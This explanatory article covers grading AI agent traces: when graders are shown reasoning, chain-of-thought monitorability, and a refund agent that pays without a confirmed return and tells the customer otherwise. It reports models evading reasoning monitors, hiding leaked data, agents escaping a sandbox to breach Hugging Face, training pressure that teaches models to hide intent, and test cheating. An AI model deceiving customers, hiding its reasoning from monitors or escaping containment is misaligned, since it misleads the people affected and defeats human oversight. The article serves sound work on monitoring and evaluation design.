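- **Outcome tests** use a property that researchers can measure, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

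The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest runs scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

OpenAI ran the monitor on the reasoning alone, on the actions and outputs alone, and on both. With the reasoning alone, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, and it generally scored lower with both too. This was mainly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from the two models.

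In two tests the gap remained even then. One measured whether a patient's opinion affected the model's answers to health questions. It did shift Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what appeared to be an independent justification, much as in Anthropic's hint experiments. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. It would therefore be a mistake to discard explanations given after the act, since they can sometimes reveal an influence that the reasoning does not show.

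Astra scored higher than Sol when only the actions and outputs were available. Some of that gain is less reassuring than it sounds, because in one test both models secretly leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that OpenAI's findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Those instructions don't account for the decline, though, because the scores above come from tests in which OpenAI put no pressure on the model to hide anything.

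Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. OpenAI tested this partly with tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, which kept the model from moving its working into a tool call or the final output. OpenAI also cites UK AISI's evaluations, which suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. In adversarial tests, Astra was far better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its content or style in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

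OpenAI is still looking for the cause of this increase in control, but it is fairly sure that the cause was neither direct grading of the reasoning nor a change in the model's architecture. The trend seems to have continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

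OpenAI's customers can't observe this directly because they receive summaries instead of the raw text. But a summary can't include information missing from the reasoning, so the summaries will probably become less informative too.

### Plans, false messages and incomplete summaries

Some text fits more than one of the seven kinds in the table. Suppose a refund agent writes "pay first, check the return later" to a notes file at the start of a run. The note is reasoning, because it sets out what the agent is about to do. Saving it is also an action, because a later run or another agent may read the note and follow it. A program that strips `reasoning` parts from a trace would leave the note, because its text is in the arguments of a tool call.

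A workable test is to count writing as an action if anything outside the model call can read the text or act on it. A grader can then judge that action like any other. The note is still evidence of what the agent intended, and better evidence than a justification written after the payment, but it isn't proof because agents don't always follow their own plans.

The same question applies to tool arguments on a smaller scale. If `pay_refund` had a field for the reason and the agent entered "return confirmed", the payment service might store a false statement in its ledger. The agent may have written the same words in its reasoning a moment earlier, where they affected nobody else directly.

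A false message to another agent is conduct, so a grader should mark it as a false statement whatever the sender's reasoning contains. Suppose the shop's agent tells the bank's agent, "Return received, please refund 240 dollars," when no return has arrived. The bank's agent can't query the returns database, so it pays. The reasoning matters for the narrower question of whether the shop's agent misread the lookup or read the status correctly and reported something else.

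Summaries can mislead by leaving things out. Suppose the raw reasoning before the payment was "The lookup returned 'not received', but this customer has waited long enough. Treat the return as confirmed." A summary could shorten this to "Treating the return as confirmed and issuing the refund." That describes the plan fairly but omits the lookup result, so an investigator would probably mistake a deliberate breach of the rule for carelessness. A statement in a summary probably reflects something similar in the raw text, but an investigator can infer very little from a statement's absence.

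### Classifying the text of the refund run

| Text | Kind | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The refund rule and the customer's request | Input | What the shop and the customer asked for |
| The requests for `lookup_return` and `pay_refund` | Actions | What the agent told the harness to do |
| "Not received" and "paid" | Observations | What the two tools returned |
| "The return is confirmed, so the refund can go ahead." | Reasoning, probably a summary | That the model's reasoning treated the return as confirmed |
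| "Your return was confirmed and the money is on its way." | Explanation after the act, and also conduct | That the agent made a false statement to the customer |

The run contains no commentary, saved plans or messages to other agents.

The reasoning seems to be a summary, because the sentence has about 12 tokens but the span for the second model call records 52 reasoning tokens. A few of those could be formatting, but most of the original text is probably missing. The missing text could have contained an honest misreading of "not received", or a reason to ignore it.

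The final answer repeats the claim that the return was confirmed, but this is hardly independent evidence that the model had misread the lookup. The model probably had its earlier reasoning in its input when it wrote to the customer, and may have repeated the claim from there. The input to the third model call is 114 tokens longer than the input to the second, which is enough for all 96 tokens the second call generated, including its reasoning, and the payment's short result.

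To find out more, the shop could test the agent the way researchers test faithfulness, running the prepared task 20 times with the lookup returning "received" and 20 times with "not received". If the agent pays in nearly every run either way, the return's status isn't causing the payments, and reasoning that cites it is unfaithful. If the agent pays in all 20 "received" runs and only one "not received" run, it normally relies on the lookup, and a misreading becomes the more likely explanation for the 240 dollar payment.

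## Which reasoning graders should not see

The shop can use 40 test runs to find out whether its agent's reasoning is generally faithful, but it can't do this for every live order. A grader that reads the refund run's reasoning therefore gets a confident statement that the return is confirmed, with no easy way to tell how far to trust it. The argument for withholding that statement when grading task success rests on four claims:

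- The grade concerns what the agent did.
- Reasoning is the agent's own account of what it did and why.
- That account influences judges, even when it is wrong.
- The agent's actions and the observations it received are enough to determine the grade.

All four hold for the refund rule, but some of them are weaker elsewhere.

### Grades that depend on the agent's reasons

The refund rule concerns a payment and a return, so the agent's reasons don't affect the grade, even when the agent pays without looking up the return and the parcel happens to have arrived. A strict grader can fail that run without seeing the reasoning, because the trace has no `lookup_return` call before the payment.

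Some rules depend on the agent's reasons for acting. Suppose the shop allows refunds as compensation for damage but forbids them in response to threats of a bad review. If a customer reports a damaged parcel and also threatens a bad review, a refund could follow the rule or break it, depending on why the agent paid it. A grader would need the reasoning to tell which, and could still get it wrong if the reasoning is unfaithful. The shop would do better to require a photo of the damage before any payment, because a grader can check that from the tool calls.

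### Reasoning as the agent's own account

A model normally generates reasoning to reach an answer, not to convince a grader, so "self-report" is a slightly inaccurate label for it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer and does not penalise the model for what the reasoning contains.

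Until recently, models were also bad at shaping their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that tested how often more than 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10 percent. The same models followed instructions about their final answers 37.8 to 69.3 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra has far greater control over its reasoning, so poor control is now a much weaker reason to trust the reasoning of new models.

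An agent can also mislead a judge without trying to, for example by misreading the result of a lookup. Davies and Bearman (2026) similarly say in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that biased reasoning can mislead monitors even when the agent doesn't intend it to.

### How far reasoning influences judges

In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), altering web agents' reasoning but not their actions or observations raised judges' false passes by up to 90 percent across 800 runs.

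The 90 percent is a relative increase in the share of failed runs that a judge wrongly passed, not a rise of 90 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the share nearly doubled, from 29.2 percent with the original reasoning to about 56 percent, a rise of 27.3 points.

| Judge | Failed runs passed with original reasoning | Rise with altered reasoning | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 percent | 27.3 points | 94 percent |
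| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6 percent | 7.8 points | 50 percent |
| o4-mini | 6.4 percent | 7.5 points | 117 percent |

The rows don't all use the same kind of altered reasoning, so they can't be used to rank the judges. They do show why the relative increase is a poor guide. The increase for o4-mini is larger than the study's headline number only because its original rate was so low. The rise in percentage points is more useful to a shop that wants to know how many bad refunds would get through.

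The researchers had another model rewrite the reasoning, so the study shows how far judges can go wrong but doesn't measure how often ordinary agents cause such errors. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 provided the grades used as correct for 500 of the 800 runs, and its verdicts matched one person's on a set of 50 tasks.

The judges had to interpret screenshots, which might have made them rely more on the agent's words. GPT-4o's rise fell from 27.3 to 17.5 points when written descriptions replaced the screenshots, so difficulty with images explains only part of the effect. The smaller figure probably applies better to the refund run, where all the observations are text.

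### What actions and observations leave out

The refund run's two tool calls are easy to understand without commentary. A web agent's actions are often less clear, since a click on element 147 means little without a description of that element. When the researchers removed the original reasoning from the judges' input, many judges passed fewer of the runs that had succeeded, with the largest drop, 13 percentage points, for o4-mini. Precision (the share of passes that were right) hardly improved. The researchers think the judges failed to interpret some actions without the reasoning around them.

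A harness can supply much of this context itself. If it records that element 147 was a button labelled "Go", the judge no longer needs the agent to explain the click.

A description of an agent's actions, however detailed, isn't enough to determine its intent. An agent that misread the lookup and one that knew the return hadn't arrived could make identical tool calls and send the customer the same false message. Both runs fail the refund check, but only the second involves deception, and the shop would respond to it very differently.

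Graders can spot some cheating without seeing the agent's reasoning, for example when an agent opens a file of hidden answers. An agent that writes a fixed value into a program is harder to judge, because the value could be a placeholder the agent forgot to replace or a way to pass a test it couldn't pass honestly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat.

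### Monitors with and without reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. According to OpenAI, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that read only its actions and final outputs. With o4-mini as the agent, giving the monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning.

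The advantage varied between tests. Monitorability was very low in Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect when a model is reasoning about how to please the user. The tests may be less realistic than live work, and each covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, while keeping the earlier reasoning in the model's input. The follow-up questions helped monitors, especially when the model had originally reasoned little, but they helped less when the monitor could read only the new answers and not the new reasoning. A team that uses a hosted model sees only the answers, or at best a summary of the reasoning, so it should expect the smaller benefit.

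Developers have since made this comparison part of their safety reports. Davies and Bearman trace the practice to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether agents can carry out sabotage unnoticed. Google DeepMind compares monitors that read actions, reasoning, or both. The tasks and metrics differ too much to show which developer's models are easiest to monitor. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its suite so that others can report results on the same tests, although some tests rely on private or restricted data.

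Davies and Bearman regard the gap between monitors that see reasoning and monitors that don't as a measure of how much reasoning helps oversight. OpenAI's results imply a smaller gap for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the gap keeps shrinking, showing reasoning to a monitor will help less.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their internal data through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation without writing anything down. Monitors that read only the actions did much worse than monitors that also read the reasoning. On some tasks, their performance also fell faster as the researchers increased the number of loops. In several examples from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the final answer became shorter and no longer mentioned the hint behind it, while the reasoning still did. The researchers picked these examples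 by hand, and the model is tiny by current standards. The result still matters because press reports suggest that Astra has a looped design, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this.

It also matters whether a model needed to write out its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that existing tests don't separate a model's tendency to reason in writing from its need to do so. A model may need written reasoning to plan a complicated break-in, but not to pay a refund. The shop's agent could probably ignore the lookup without writing about it, so a monitor's failure to find anything suspicious would be weak evidence that the agent hadn't ignored it.

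OpenAI has also tested its monitoring on a real incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after it knew what had happened, and the replay doesn't show how much reviewing the reasoning contributed to the alert.

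### Why training is a separate case

A grade changes the agent only if it is used for training. In reinforcement learning, the grade becomes a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the reasoning, training can change what the model writes there.

Suppose the shop trains its agent with a badly written check that tests only whether a refund was completed. In one attempt, the agent skips the lookup and writes in its reasoning that nobody will check. In another, it skips the lookup without comment. Both get full marks. The shop then adds a penalty for reasoning that mentions skipping checks, so only the second kind of attempt gets full marks. The penalty may discourage some improper payments, but the agent can also avoid it by leaving out one sentence. If the agent learns to do that instead, it will break the rule as often as before, and a monitor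 will no longer be able to detect this from its reasoning.

Rewarding good reasoning has a similar problem. An agent that earns marks for writing "I have checked the return" may learn to write that even when it hasn't.

Baker and colleagues studied this risk in 2025. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, penalising certain content in the reasoning pressures models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists open research questions, including which kinds of training pressure make reasoning harder to monitor.

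OpenAI's stated practice follows from this concern. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under guidelines OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so misconduct visible in the model's actions can lower its reward. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployed models.

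The shop can easily turn passes into a form of reward by accident, for example by later training a new agent on live runs that passed. It should select runs for training using only scores from graders that didn't read the reasoning.

**Accidental exposure.** AI companies have accidentally given graders access to models' reasoning during training. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, this happened in part of the training of several recent OpenAI models and in 8 percent of training episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood examined the evidence that OpenAI's models had suffered no serious damage. OpenAI had found no easily measured effect on the affected graders' rewards, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about the same.

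Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI but explained how these checks could have missed damage. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of those runs, and the grader lowered the reward only then, the penalty would affect 1.5 runs in every 100,000 (Redwood's post gives 1.5 in 10,000, which seems to be an error). Average rewards would hardly change, and the monitorability tests might not cover such goals, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning them.

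Redwood thinks even a very small share of such a large training run could exceed the amounts used in almost all published experiments, although the corrected figure makes this less certain. Nearly all of OpenAI's own experiments had more affected samples than any released model had, and the experiments didn't substantially change the properties of reasoning that OpenAI measured. Redwood worries that rare admissions of bad goals may respond differently from those properties.

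Keeping reasoning away from graders doesn't fully protect it from indirect training pressure. Redwood notes that training on final outputs can also affect the reasoning, and that new models may inherit problems when developers train them on text from older ones. It therefore warns against focusing too much on direct grading of reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) challenges the idea of leaving reasoning alone during training. Ordinary training rewards solving the task, so it may not preserve details that only a monitor needs. The paper proposes training models to keep those details in their reasoning. This substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including some trained directly against a monitor.

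This aims to make the reasoning contain more information, so it differs from penalising suspicious sentences. But a developer who tries it on a commercial model needs tests that are not used in training. Otherwise it would be hard to tell informative reasoning from reasoning that merely satisfies the training method.

### Objections to withholding reasoning

The most obvious alternative is to show the judge everything and tell it to check the agent's claims against the observations. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that told judges to base their decision on the actions and screenshots, and warned them that the agent's thoughts might mislead them. It helped, but not enough:

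| Judge | Rise in false passes with the ordinary prompt | Rise with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

More computation also gave only a partial defence. Taking a majority vote among 32 verdicts instead of 4 cut GPT-4o's relative rise from about 93 to 84 percent, but used eight times the computation. Judges that the warnings made harder to mislead also failed more of the runs that had succeeded. The researchers conclude that these measures mostly made judges stricter, without making them better at telling real success from apparent success.

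A more serious objection is that withholding reasoning also causes grading errors. Suppose the shop used a judge that behaved like o4-mini in that study. Of the shop's 100,000 monthly runs, 94,500 are good and 5,500 are failures. Withholding reasoning could make the judge fail about 12,300 more good runs, or 13 percent of all good runs. Showing it could make the judge pass about 410 more bad runs, even if every failed run had misleading reasoning. On those figures, withholding reasoning makes sense only if a false pass is at least 30 times as bad as a false fail.

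That may be true when a false pass hides a 240 dollar loss and a false fail takes a minute of an employee's time. The calculation also overstates the drawback for refunds, where the tool calls are clearer than clicks on a web page. If a judge still can't interpret an action, the shop can let it answer "cannot tell" and send the run to a person. The shop should check the refund rule itself with a program, which doesn't need the agent's explanation.

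Newer judges may be harder to mislead than the ones in the study. The shop can test this by having its judge grade the same runs with and without the reasoning, then comparing both sets of grades with an end-state check. If the judge is more accurate with the reasoning and doesn't pass more failed runs, withholding the reasoning has little benefit for that agent. The shop should repeat the test after upgrading the agent or the judge, since a new agent may write more persuasive reasoning.

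### What to show for each purpose

| Purpose | What to show | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The request, tool calls, observations and end state, plus the final answer if it is part of the task | Reasoning and the agent's comments on its own progress |
| Rule compliance | The rule in force, the relevant tool calls and results, and their times | Reasoning, unless the rule itself concerns the agent's reasons |
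| Intent | The full trace, including reasoning, messages, saved plans and the final answer | The task score, so that it doesn't influence the monitor |
| Diagnosis | The full trace, exact model inputs, versions and settings | Nothing relevant, apart from personal data the investigator doesn't need |
| Training reward | The same evidence as for task success or rule compliance | Reasoning in any form, and any score from a grader that read it |

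A grader that assesses the final answer should also receive the lookup's result, so that it can check what the agent told the customer.

### Filtering the refund run

The filter should work on a copy of the trace so that the original stays complete. Because OpenTelemetry gives each part of a message a type, the first step takes only a few lines of code:

```python
def without_reasoning(messages):
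    return [
        {**m, "parts": [p for p in m["parts"]
                        if p["type"] != "reasoning"]}
        for m in messages
    ]
```

The shop has to apply this function to both the input and output messages of every model call. In the refund run, the second call's output contains "The return is confirmed, so the refund can go ahead". If the harness sent that sentence back to the model with the payment's result, the third call's input also contains it, and a filter that cleans only outputs will miss that copy.

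Even after this step, the final answer still tells the customer that the return was confirmed. A busier run could have the same claim in several other places:

| Place | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | "Return confirmed, paying now" before a tool call | Remove it, unless the grade covers what the agent told people |
| Fields in a message | An assessment of the previous step beside the next action | Keep only the action |
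| Tool arguments | A `reason` field containing "return confirmed" | Keep the order number and amount, and remove the reason |
| Files and memories | A note the agent saved and later read back | Mark the text as the agent's own, or remove it |
| Summaries of earlier steps | "Return confirmed, refund approved" in a later model input | Replace the summary with the original tool results |
| Earlier grades | A judge's explanation that quotes the reasoning | Remove evaluation events |

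Agents commonly put their reasoning in fields of a message. *Gaming the Judge* reproduces the instructions for Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. They require each response to include an assessment of whether the last step succeeded, a memory and the next goal, all in the same block of data as the action. OpenTelemetry could record all of this as one ordinary `text` part, so removing `reasoning` parts would leave the agent's self-assessment in place.

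The agent's own text is easiest to overlook when it is in a file. If the agent writes "return confirmed" to a file and opens it later, that text comes back as a tool result. A judge could then mistake the agent's own claim for independent evidence. The filter has to check who wrote the text as well as which tool returned it.

With so many places to check, it is safer to build the grader's view from a list of permitted fields than to remove forbidden ones. For the refund rule, the list is short:

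```text
Rule        Refund an order only if the return has arrived.
14:02:05    lookup_return   order A-1182
14:02:06    result          not received
14:02:10    pay_refund      order A-1182, 240 USD
14:02:11    result          paid
```

The shop can test the filter by searching its output for phrases from the reasoning it removed. A search for "confirmed" would find the final answer if someone had added it to the list by mistake. The search would miss a paraphrase such as "the parcel is back with us", so a person should also read a few filtered traces whenever the harness changes.

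### Grading first and revealing the reasoning afterwards

The shop doesn't have to choose between an unbiased grade and evidence about intent. It can get both by using the reasoning only after it has fixed the score:

1. Filter a copy of the trace for the question the grader has to answer.
2. Grade the filtered copy.
3. Save the score where nobody can overwrite it, along with the filter's version and the evidence the grader received.
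4. Give the full trace, without the score, to a monitor in a new model call.
5. Save the monitor's finding under a different name, such as `IntentReview`.

The monitor should have its own questions, such as whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule, planned to mislead someone or tried to exploit the grader, rather than whether the refund was proper. It should cite the span that supports each finding so that a person can check it. It also makes sense to use a different model from the agent's, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol adopt the point of view of the agents it read about.

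A suspicious sentence in a model's reasoning shouldn't change the score by itself, but it can help a reviewer find evidence that justifies changing it. Suppose a test run passes and its reasoning mentions a file with the expected answers. The reviewer can look for a tool call that opened the file. If there is one, the team can correct the score and cite that call. Otherwise, the original score stands, though the team may want to find out how information about the file reached the model.

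The monitor has to read some of the runs that passed, because successful cheating produces a pass. If reading all of them costs too much, the team can give the monitor a sample.

This order applies only to grading finished runs. A monitor that can block a payment has to read the reasoning before the payment goes out, so it can't wait for a score. The shop should keep the monitor's warnings out of the grader's copy, since a warning could influence the grader as much as the reasoning could.

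In the refund run, the grader sees "not received" followed by a payment and fails the run. The monitor then reads the reasoning, which is probably only a summary and can't establish what the model intended. The monitor should therefore be able to report "intent unclear". If it had to choose between an honest mistake and deception, it would give the shop a guess that looked like a finding.
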